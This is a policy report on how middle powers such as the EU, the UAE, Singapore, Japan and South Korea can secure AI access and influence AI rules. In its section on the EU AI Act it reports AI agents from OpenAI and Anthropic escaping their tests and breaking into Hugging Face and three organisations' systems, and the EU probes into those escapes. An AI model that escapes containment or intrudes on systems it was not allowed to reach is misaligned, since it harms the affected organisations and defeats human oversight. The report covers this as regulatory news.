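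How much of the gain from AI stays with the user depends on competition among suppliers. Suppose AI saves 3% of the working time of an employee who costs €60,000 a year. That time is worth €1,800 a year, and a €25 monthly subscription costs €300, so the employer keeps more than 80% of the benefit. A supplier with no rivals could charge far more, so cheap Chinese models help European buyers even when they choose an American one.

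Those gains depend on companies making good use of the time they save, and early evidence on that is discouraging. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time in 2023 and 2024 but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Models have improved greatly since then, but even Denmark, which has the EU's highest rate of business AI use, did not see results right away.

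Mistral says it would be a strategic mistake for Europe to settle for applications, because much of the value stays with whoever builds the frontier models. Mistral sells models, so it has an interest in this view. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Nolan that if Europe's models trail by only a few percentage points, closing the gap may not be worth an all-out race. Her argument works well for translation or legal research but less well for cybersecurity, where the leading American models did more than twice as well as Kimi K3 at attacking Google's Chrome browser. A European bank that defends itself with a weaker model may miss a flaw that an attacker with a stronger one finds. Europe's cybersecurity agency waited months for Anthropic's Mythos 5, although the EU was one of the company's large markets.

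## Four strategies for middle powers

A government that does not want to wait months for the best AI, or lose it suddenly, has four choices. It can align with one superpower and accept that power's technology in return for access. It can hedge by buying from both superpowers, build its own AI, or pool money and skills with other middle powers. Chatham House, a London think tank, offers a similar list but has "specialise" in place of "build", which means becoming indispensable in one link of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has done with ASML. Few countries follow only one strategy. Japan buys its AI chips from the United States but is developing its own models for robots.

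### Align: the United Arab Emirates

The UAE has a small population, but it can offer American companies energy and capital in return for chips. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, a programme of giant data centres that OpenAI and its partners began in the United States. G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, plans a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. A gigawatt could power roughly 730,000 Nvidia H100s. G42 expects the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

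In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE onto the list of America's closest export-control partners. Its rule lets G42 and its cloud division, Core42, buy advanced AI chips without a licence, and lets eight American companies do the same for their data centres there. Singapore still needs licences for some of these chips.

G42 and Core42 lose this access in April 2027 unless they get fresh approval from the Commerce Department or "become U.S. companies", a phrase from the rule quoted in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). American export-control specialists had never seen such a condition and did not know how a company could meet it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 might only have to register in an American state, or might have to sell a majority stake to American owners. June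 Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status rather than restructure the companies.

Alignment can also make a country's data centres a military target. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had hit another Amazon site, in Bahrain, because it provided intelligence to the American military. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones. Gulf governments are now discussing "digital embassies", servers on foreign soil that remain under the owner's laws. Estonia already keeps copies of its core databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission.

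The UAE has still got more from Washington than Saudi Arabia has. In 2025 the United States allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. But Saudi Arabia depends on a licence that Washington can revoke, whereas the UAE has a standing status in American regulations. Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Park thinks the UAE's defence ties and its cooperation against chip smuggling help to explain why the two countries are treated differently.

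The main weakness of alignment is that the stronger partner can change the terms after the weaker one has committed. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks American cloud companies are now too entangled with the Gulf for Washington to reverse course. The April deadline will test this. If Washington renews the companies' access without demanding American ownership, he is probably right. If it insists on ownership, the UAE will have to choose between access to chips and ownership of its national champion.

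### Alignment for Europe

*Europe 2031*, published in June 2026 by a group of AI researchers including Maximilian Negele, makes the European case for securing access to American AI through a fictional account of the next five years. In 2027, Germany and France propose a law requiring European AI for critical public services. Hackers then get hold of a powerful open model, and the organisations that end up paying ransoms are those that have already switched to weaker European providers. In 2029, the United States rations frontier AI by country and puts most of Europe in the second tier.

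The scenario's dates are guesses, but it is useful for explaining how a country can control its own AI and still be less safe. Attackers will use the best model they can get. Within days of the scenario's publication, Washington cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, the scenario had placed this event in 2029.

Negele and his co-authors want Europe to build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity, partly with American providers. The data centres would stay under European jurisdiction, and Europe would get guaranteed access to frontier models in return. They recommend combining this alignment with the United States with a coalition of middle powers.

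Critics doubt that the guarantee would be worth much. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* argues that it is incoherent to warn that Americans could cut off access overnight and then propose more American infrastructure. Frederike Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, objects that the scenario dramatises the harm of ignoring a real danger but leaves out what Europe would lose by preparing for one that never comes. If open models stay close to the frontier, for instance, Europe could give up land, electricity and bargaining power for access it could have bought cheaply.

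Under the June order, a contract with Anthropic would not have protected a European bank's access, because the company was legally required to obey the US government. An effective guarantee would have to come from Washington and carry serious consequences if broken.

American data centres on European soil would give Europe some security. Once a foreign company has built a mine, the host government can demand better terms because the company cannot move it. Economists who study mining call this the "obsolescing bargain". A data centre gives its host less power than a mine, because its chips need replacing after a few years and a closed model is of little use without its developer. Europe's bargaining position would be strongest just after construction and would weaken as the equipment aged.

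### Hedge: Southeast Asia

Hedging means buying from both powers so that neither can use the country's dependence to coerce it. Ryan Hass of Brookings recommended it to Southeast Asia in Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition* (2025). He advised governments there to tell Washington and Beijing plainly what they need, and not to choose technology on the basis of values or ideology. American and Chinese companies both have a significant presence in the data-centre industries of Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, so the region gets investment from each.

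Hass argues for hedging partly because he thinks heavy American pressure to reject Chinese technology could push countries towards it. A hedging country therefore has some protection as long as the United States and China each fear losing it to the other. Open-weight models also help because they are cheap to keep in reserve. Singapore has gone furthest in hedging. It has joined Pax Silica and has a flagship language model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

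Hedging requires money and skilled staff. A ministry that uses two suppliers has to store data in formats that work with both, test both systems and employ people who understand them. Chatham House warns that dependence on one supplier can build up unnoticed through software connections, data formats and staff who know only one product.

A backup supplier is a kind of insurance. Suppose a company spends €10 million a year on AI, and keeping a second supplier ready costs another €1 million a year. A sudden cut-off would cost the company €15 million without the backup and €3 million with it, so the backup saves €12 million per cut-off. It is worth buying if the company expects more than one cut-off every 12 years. The June suspension has probably led many companies to raise their estimates of that risk.

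Hedging works less well for chips than for models, because Huawei has few chips to spare for buyers such as a Malaysian data centre. Most countries that buy from both powers combine American chips with a mix of American and Chinese models, which leaves them much more exposed to Washington than to Beijing.

Exclusivity demands are therefore most dangerous when Washington attaches them to chips. The State Department's draft letter of August 2026 did not do this, but the Commerce Department's rule on remote access comes close. Hass's prediction of a backlash probably holds for models and cloud services, where China offers alternatives, but governments cannot retaliate by switching to other chips if no one can supply them. Beijing could also make hedging harder by limiting foreign access to new Chinese models.

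### Build: Europe's sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order on Anthropic's models, the European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not depend on others "for the technologies that keep our hospitals running" (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The package contains two draft laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, and strategies for open-source software and for AI in the energy system.

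Supporters of building can argue that domestic capacity is the only kind a foreign government cannot switch off, and that Europe has to start before its hospitals and factories become too tied to foreign systems to move. They can also argue that every euro a European ministry spends on an American cloud helps pay for the next American data centre.

The Cloud and AI Development Act would try to redirect some of that spending. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* describes the act's four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for more sensitive public uses. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, says the rules would reserve some government cloud contracts for European providers. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission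 wants those providers to double their share of the European cloud market to 30%. The act also aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity by 2035, from about 12 gigawatts, according to the Belfer Center.

The direct cost to public bodies looks manageable. Agence Europe gives a total estimate of €820 million to €4.4 billion, including a shared cloud platform. A medium-sized town would pay about €1 million a year for five years and a ministry about €3.5 million. The cost of moving existing systems is harder to estimate, so the final bill could be higher.

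The indirect cost is harder to measure. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, argues that a strict ban on foreign computing power would hurt European users more than the excluded providers, because the users would lose access to the most productive tools. It also points out that European ownership does not make data immune from foreign law. In *King v. OVH*, a Canadian order reached data that a European company held in Europe. The Centre for European Reform thinks the package leaves open the basic question of whether Europe wants to become richer or safer when it cannot do both.

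The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the draft laws and can amend them. Brookings considers the cloud proposal a small step because its wording may not change what public bodies buy.

### What the gigafactories will cost

The gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres, are the most concrete part of Europe's effort to build. On 30 July 2026 the EU's supercomputing body invited bids to build up to seven of them (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each, and three would have at least 100,000 each (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*, 2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips, roughly the scale of the single cluster planned in Abu Dhabi.

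Each site could handle large AI training runs. Even 75,000 chips no faster than H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 44 days.

The headline sum is €30 billion (about $35 billion), most of which the Commission hopes companies will invest. The comparison below uses the $700 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend in 2026.

| | Amount | Share of the five firms' 2026 spending |
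|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | €30 billion | 5% |
| EU and national public money | up to €10 billion | 1.7% |
| Firm EU commitment plus the minimum national match | about €2 billion | 0.3% |

Even these shares overstate Europe's relative spending, because it will be spread over several years. The EU has firmly committed about €1 billion. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which member states have not yet agreed.

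Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and participating governments will promise to buy computing time once a site is running, with the EU's promise limited to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Private partners have to raise the money for construction themselves. With the matching national share, public authorities would guarantee about a third of that cost, and operators would have to find other customers to cover the rest.

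Those customers may be American, since the tender allows the big cloud companies to act as early anchor customers, and the services they run "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Bidders with such customers must plan how to attract more European ones over time. A gigafactory could open in Europe with European public money, Nvidia chips and an American company as its main user. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the winners can get hardware, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

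The original 12 November deadline for bids has already slipped. EuroHPC JU moved it to 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized sites, so that governments could finish their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the large sites moved to 3 December and then, according to El Derecho, to 30 December. Spain's government, Telefónica and Santander are among the partners in one bid. Deutsche Telekom is considering another bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

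The Commission plans to choose winners in early 2027, and the sites should open about 18 months later. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, it will be about four times as large by mid-2028 as it is today. Europe's 600,000 chips would then represent a share of world capacity only a quarter as large as they would have in 2026.

A bigger effort would cost much more. In *Digital Sovereignty*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, Nicklas Lundblad roughly estimates that matching American cloud and AI companies would cost €500 billion, or nearly $600 billion, over ten years. Lundblad used to work on public policy for Google DeepMind. His total, including chips, software, online services and higher pay for engineers, is €3.6 trillion. Almost half of that is growth he expects Europe to lose while it catches up, assuming a loss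 of 1% a year. He recommends spending €300 billion on international partnerships instead.

Lundblad's figure for cloud and AI now looks low. His appendix compares it with the €150 billion a year that five American companies were spending, so it equalled more than three years of their investment. At this year's pace, they would spend Lundblad's full figure in about ten months. Still, €50 billion a year is only about 0.3% of the EU's GDP. Europe could afford it, but its governments would have to agree on taxes or joint borrowing.

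Europe also trails the frontier in model performance. *Tech race*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), finds one European model among the world's 64 best. That model, Mistral's Large 4, was released in October 2026 and is roughly a year behind its American competitors. If the length of task that leading models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a model a year behind can handle tasks about a tenth as long as the leading models can.

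### Pool: Japan, South Korea and Europe

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty" to reduce the cost of building AI. Countries would share the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres and testing, while each kept control of its own applications. Europe, Japan and South Korea would start with AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids. Because China is very strong in robots, the group would concentrate on places where a regulator might refuse a Chinese controller, however cheap.

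Japan already has a project that could be the core. Noetra, which was selected by a government agency and has 44 investors, is developing models for robots. Its research partners include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. It plans a general model that handles text, images and other data by about fiscal 2028, and a model for robots by about 2030. Factories hold data that American software companies lack, and rival manufacturers can train a shared model without letting the raw data leave their plants. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, so Washington could still interrupt the project.

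South Korea's government supports several competing groups of companies through its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. Four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to the country's science ministry. They are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. South Korea's advantage in a coalition is that it also makes the fast memory that every advanced AI chip depends on.

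Europe would bring money and customers. Its public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed 1% of that to the coalition's products, companies would have €20 billion of orders a year, twice the total public money behind the gigafactories. Japanese and South Korean suppliers could bid for European contracts, and European suppliers could bid for theirs. Companies could also borrow against signed orders before they had sold anything.

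Brookings compares Airbus with Gaia-X to explain why orders matter. Europe's Airbus aircraft programme had a company responsible for the product, a balance sheet and airlines that placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European attempt to link cloud providers into a common system, had a standards association, little capital and no single organisation that had to deliver a product. After years of meetings and pilot projects, it had not produced a European rival to the American cloud companies.

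The Airbus comparison is good evidence about organisation but less useful about timing. Airbus began in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. An aircraft design can sell for decades, so a late entrant has time to catch up, whereas a frontier model can lose its lead in months. Industrial AI falls between the two because hospitals and railways replace their systems slowly, so Brookings' choice of that market makes more sense than trying to overtake OpenAI.

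At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron called for a "third way" and invited countries such as India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to join, GZERO Media reported. Countries that did not want to become vassals of either superpower would pool computing power and investment to build an advanced open-source model, according to The Brussels Times' *French President slams international inaction on Gaza*.

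An open model is attractive because no member could cut off the others, but it also gives countries a reason not to pay. Suppose ten governments each contribute €5 billion, and the finished model is worth €8 billion to each of them, a gain of €3 billion. If one government leaves and the other nine build a model that is a tenth less useful, the one that left pays nothing and gains €7.2 billion. Every government has the same incentive to leave. To solve this, Brookings proposes giving members access in proportion to what they contribute, but a model under that rule would not be fully open.

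At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together so that the great powers could not deal with them one by one. In September he discussed AI rules with Macron and proposed a global "technological stability" body, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*. That body would help set rules but would not give Canada any computing power. Canada announced a C$2.3 billion (US$1.6 billion) national AI strategy in June, a modest sum next to the cost of the gigafactories.

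In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Siyi Liu (2026) prefers small groups whose members make different parts of the same product. Such groups don't need a shared model or a world body. For example, in light-based components for AI chips, France's Soitec supplies the base material, Israel's Tower Semiconductor supplies the wafers, and Sweden's Sivers and the American company Lumentum supply the lasers. These companies already need each other, so they have less reason to defect than governments in a voluntary club.

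Any significant pooling would probably provoke Washington. According to Brookings, the United States might attach conditions to chip licences, write tighter limits into cloud contracts or use its military alliances to discourage members. In its draft letter, the State Department objected to "duplicative initiatives", a phrase broad enough to cover a project between Tokyo, Seoul and Brussels that had nothing to do with China. Stocks of spare chips would give a coalition time but would not replace Nvidia as a supplier.

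### The dispute over leverage

Coalitions and alignment both work better if middle powers have something the superpowers need. Chip-making equipment is the best candidate. ECFR calculates that the G7 and EU economies, together with South Korea and Taiwan, supplied 81% of China's imports of this equipment in 2024, about $38 billion out of $47 billion. Japan alone supplied 30% and the Netherlands 21%.

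These figures are good evidence of leverage over China, but they don't establish that middle powers have leverage over the United States. The G7 includes the United States, so part of the 81% is American. Washington also imposed the recent cut-offs of models and chips that worried middle powers most. To get better terms from Washington, Japan and the Netherlands would have to threaten the factories in Taiwan and the United States that make chips for American companies. That would damage their own exporters and alarm the United States, which protects them. Brookings advises them not to use their position as a threat.

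Leverage can also disappear with use, because restrictions encourage the target to make the restricted goods itself. Liu recalls that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed domestic suppliers. The share held by ECFR's group has also fallen, from 89% to 81% in a decade, mainly because South Korea, Taiwan and the United States lost ground to Singapore and Malaysia. The fall may overstate the loss of leverage, since American equipment makers have factories in both countries.

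ECFR's argument holds only if governments could keep a coalition together when a ban cost their own companies sales, and if China would concede before it found substitutes. The Dutch and Japanese restrictions of 2023 show that some coordination is possible, but they came after American lobbying, so they are weak evidence that middle powers can coordinate for their own purposes.

In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra argues against the idea that America should build the models while Europe supplies the factories and their data, with both sharing the profits. She thinks the model would absorb a company's processes, prices and trade secrets, making it very hard for the company to leave the provider. Bargaining power depends on having an alternative, and she doubts that any contract could protect a company that had lost that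 alternative.

A standard model of bargaining shows how this could happen. Suppose a factory and an AI supplier can earn €100 million together. Before they sign, the factory could earn €70 million with another supplier, and the AI supplier would earn nothing from the factory. If they split the extra €30 million equally, the factory gets 70 + 15 = €85 million. After five years of integration, switching is so disruptive that the factory could earn only €20 million without its supplier. If they renegotiate and split the extra €80 million equally, the factory gets 20 + 40 = €60 million. The AI is no better or worse than before, but €25 million has moved from the factory to the supplier.

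Caffarra supports this with the history of search engines and app stores, where European businesses depended on American platforms that later dictated terms. To prove that industrial AI will go the same way, she would have to show that factories lose their alternatives. Some customers have switched easily, as Thomson Reuters did when it replaced Claude with a model built from Qwen. But reviewing documents is much simpler than running a production line, so that case doesn't show that factories could switch as easily. Caffarra herself says that open-weight models have come closer to the American frontier. If a factory could move to one of them at a reasonable cost, its fallback would stay near €70 million and it would avoid the trap.

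Her argument is therefore strongest as advice on contracts. A manufacturer should keep its data portable, own the models trained on that data and occasionally test a replacement. The argument does not show that the manufacturer should refuse American AI.

Huang Ping, a Chinese academic, argues that European tech sovereignty may prove an "illusion" because middle powers will depend on American or Chinese technology (Wang, *EU tech sovereignty may be 'illusion' as China, US dominate AI*, 12 June 2026). He also urged Beijing to make its products "indispensable" to these countries, so he hopes for the dependence he predicts.

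He is right if sovereignty means running the whole supply chain. No middle power can do that, and Brookings agrees. But the stronger claim, that European efforts achieve nothing, holds only if control over one layer gives no protection when another stays in foreign hands. The evidence on this is mixed, since a downloaded model still works if the provider closes the user's account but doesn't protect the user from a shortage of new chips. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who writes on European regulation, argues for partial control of this kind in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026).

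### Which strategy suits which country

Alignment suits a country with a security patron and something the patron wants, such as energy, capital or land. The UAE fits this description, and Poland partly does. Poland relies on American protection against Russia and would gain little from quarrelling over chips. Such a country should get written terms for when its access can be suspended, and keep enough engineers to run an alternative if the relationship fails.

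Hedging suits trading states that face no immediate military threat and have a capable civil service. Singapore is the clearest example. Malaysia and Indonesia can hedge in models and cloud services, but not in chips. Poorer countries can hedge more cheaply with free open-weight models, though many will lack the staff to keep several systems running.

Building its own AI makes sense only for a very large economy, and then only for services that must not be interrupted. The EU could reasonably insist on controlling the AI in its tax offices, hospitals and armed forces while its advertisers and law firms buy whatever works best. Trying to match American companies in every use of AI would cost hundreds of billions of euros and leave European users with weaker tools for years.

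Pooling suits countries that hold different parts of the supply chain and can place orders with public money, above all Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands. It would also suit Canada, which has energy and researchers but a small home market. All of them rely on the United States for their defence, so they would be wise to start with products Washington has little reason to oppose, such as safer robots for hospitals, and to sign the first orders before announcing the alliance.

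## Whether middle powers can set rules for AI

Countries that don't build the leading models can still try to set the terms on which companies develop and sell them. The EU does this by requiring companies to obey its AI law if they want access to its market. Smaller states could in theory gain influence as go-betweens that both Washington and Beijing trust. Many governments also hope to write common rules, mostly through the United Nations.

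### What the EU can do to a model

The EU AI Act of 2024 places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. About 3,300 Nvidia H100 chips could do that much work in 100 days, so the act covers many models well behind the frontier. Developers of covered models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

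*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the steps the Commission's AI Office can take against an AI company. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order changes. In the most extreme case, it can restrict the model's sale or make the company withdraw it. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

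The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If it earned a fifth of that turnover in Europe, a year's ban would cost it €10 billion. A ban is the Commission's strongest power, but the Commission has good reason to hold back because a ban would also take the model away from European users.

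The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers where these are not enough. So far it has asked companies for information. In late August it sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the EU's AI Act, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

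In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had got out of their tests that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude had got into the systems of three organisations, partly through weak passwords, after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

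The case raises the difficult legal question of whether the act covers models still under test, since it exempts some research before a product's release. Some lawyers conclude that it doesn't. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a company answers for a badly secured test only after it has gone wrong. The Commission also argues that the act requires developers to assess risks that arise while they build a model. The courts may have to choose between these readings.

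### Company behaviour and American retaliation

There is weak evidence that the law influences companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the act's duties, while Meta refused. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model in the spring, before the Commission could demand it. In May a Commission spokesperson said it would secure access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once the Commission's powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September. This may not be a result of the law, because Anthropic had already offered the agency access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

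A European rule may also have no effect outside Europe. Christoph has argued elsewhere that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the longer risk report only for European customers. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and a separate European version would cost too much. Each argument can be right for some rules. Developers can easily limit extra disclosure to Europe, but if Brussels made OpenAI secure its test environments, people in other countries would be safer too.

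The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe counted 40 of the office's 140 staff working on AI safety. A report by Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Until then, the office will depend heavily on what companies choose to tell it.

Washington has already retaliated against other European technology laws. In July 2026 Trump announced a trade investigation into EU fines on American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The United States has also restricted travel by Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner (TechRadar, *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026*). American critics now object to the AI Act as well. Nagrath (*The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, 2026) argues that the act's costs fall mainly on American firms and could weaken them against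 China.

Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, told IEP Bocconi (2026), a research institute in Milan, that Trump's return to office had an immediate "chilling effect" on European regulators. He thinks the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections have weakened Trump's position, but he doubts that the EU will use its full powers while it depends so much on American technology.

Brazil's experience suggests that a middle power can force an American company to comply and still face US retaliation. In 2024 its Supreme Court blocked Elon Musk's X for more than five weeks, until the company obeyed the court's orders. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. His main complaint was the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but he also cited Brazilian court orders against American social media platforms. The European Commission has not yet fined anyone under its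 new AI powers, so the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first real test of whether it can force compliance and whether the US would retaliate.

### Certifying AI for two rivals

A state may be able to gain influence without ordering companies to do anything. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that technically capable states with ties to both powers can turn the mystery around AI to their advantage:

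1. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, even with all its parameters to hand. Tran expects this to last, partly because companies and governments benefit from secrecy.
2. Regulators therefore check procedures. They ask who tested the model and how, much as medicines regulators approve drugs on the strength of trials without always knowing how the drugs work.
3. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's AI.
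4. A third state whose audits and certificates both powers trust can do the checking, and it gains a say in the rules by doing so.

Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and examines three. South Korea uses delay. It is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. After the 2022 chip controls, it won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories. Singapore cooperates with different partners on different subjects. It published a framework for governing AI in 2019, and its audit and certification schemes are influential because much of Southeast Asia's data passes through its cables and data centres. India tries to change what the discussion is about. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved the emphasis from security and caution towards development and inclusion.

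These are real examples of influence, but no country in them checked one power's AI on behalf of the other. South Korea negotiated an exemption, but the Trump administration signalled in 2025 that it might revoke it. Singapore's framework is voluntary, and the American chip rule of November 2026 applied to Singapore despite its reputation. India changed the language of declarations. Tran does not assume that the three governments followed a deliberate strategy, and says the theory still needs testable propositions.

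If a middle power certifies that the US and China are complying with an AI agreement, its certificate is useful to each only to the extent that each trusts the certifier. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that China is breaking the agreement, and that an honest inspector would catch 80% of breaches and wrongly report one in 10% of cases where China was complying. A clean report from an honest inspector would lower Washington's estimate to about 9%. If Washington thought there was a 50% chance that Beijing had pressured the inspector into giving a clean report whatever the facts, the same report would lower the estimate only to about 21%. A country that relies on one power for its chips and on the other for its trade would have trouble convincing both that its inspectors are independent.

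The United States and China must also want an agreement. In 1986 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The offer had little effect because the Reagan administration did not want to stop testing. Middle powers may do better to start with accidents. If the US–China incident channel starts working and an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, a laboratory in a third country could examine the logs and tell both governments whether the logs are consistent with an accident.

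### Rules written together

The broadest effort is at the United Nations, where the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence each year but don't prescribe policy, and their mandate excludes military AI. Governments use the dialogue to compare approaches, but it cannot bind them.

The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Middle powers can outvote the United States at the UN, but they cannot make it accept the result. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

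On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

Smaller groups can move faster. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", so a company can skip testing it considers inappropriate without breaking its promise. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United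 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts could still be useful, because two of the signatories had AI agents escape from tests that summer.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human orders, have taken far longer. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules.

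Middle powers have made arms-control rules without the great powers before. When UN talks failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada led a separate negotiation that produced the 1997 Ottawa treaty. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could restrain its members and create some stigma against the weapons, but members bordering a country that had not joined would face the same pressure to withdraw.

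China gains from American opposition to global rules because it can present itself as the power that wants them. Members of its own organisation, WAICO, could in time adopt common technical standards that Chinese companies already meet, which would make it easier for those companies to sell in member countries, though WAICO's first plans are more modest. Kenya is a member but is drafting its own AI law, which would impose duties on developers.

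### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Countries can agree on international rules more easily when they already have similar laws at home. Schwab and colleagues looked for such laws in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, such as France, Japan, Peru and Nigeria. They read the original legal texts published by 30 July 2026, including strategies, guidance and bills, and sorted the provisions on general-purpose AI into four areas. They also recorded where a full search found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

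A study of twenty jurisdictions found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions, of which only 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these binding provisions and Brazil has 18. Ten of the jurisdictions have none of their own.

| Area | What Schwab and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Sixteen jurisdictions address it, but only the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia do so in binding law |
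| Testing models and checking claims | 136 provisions, six of them binding |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 183 provisions, including 127 prohibitions |
| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own |

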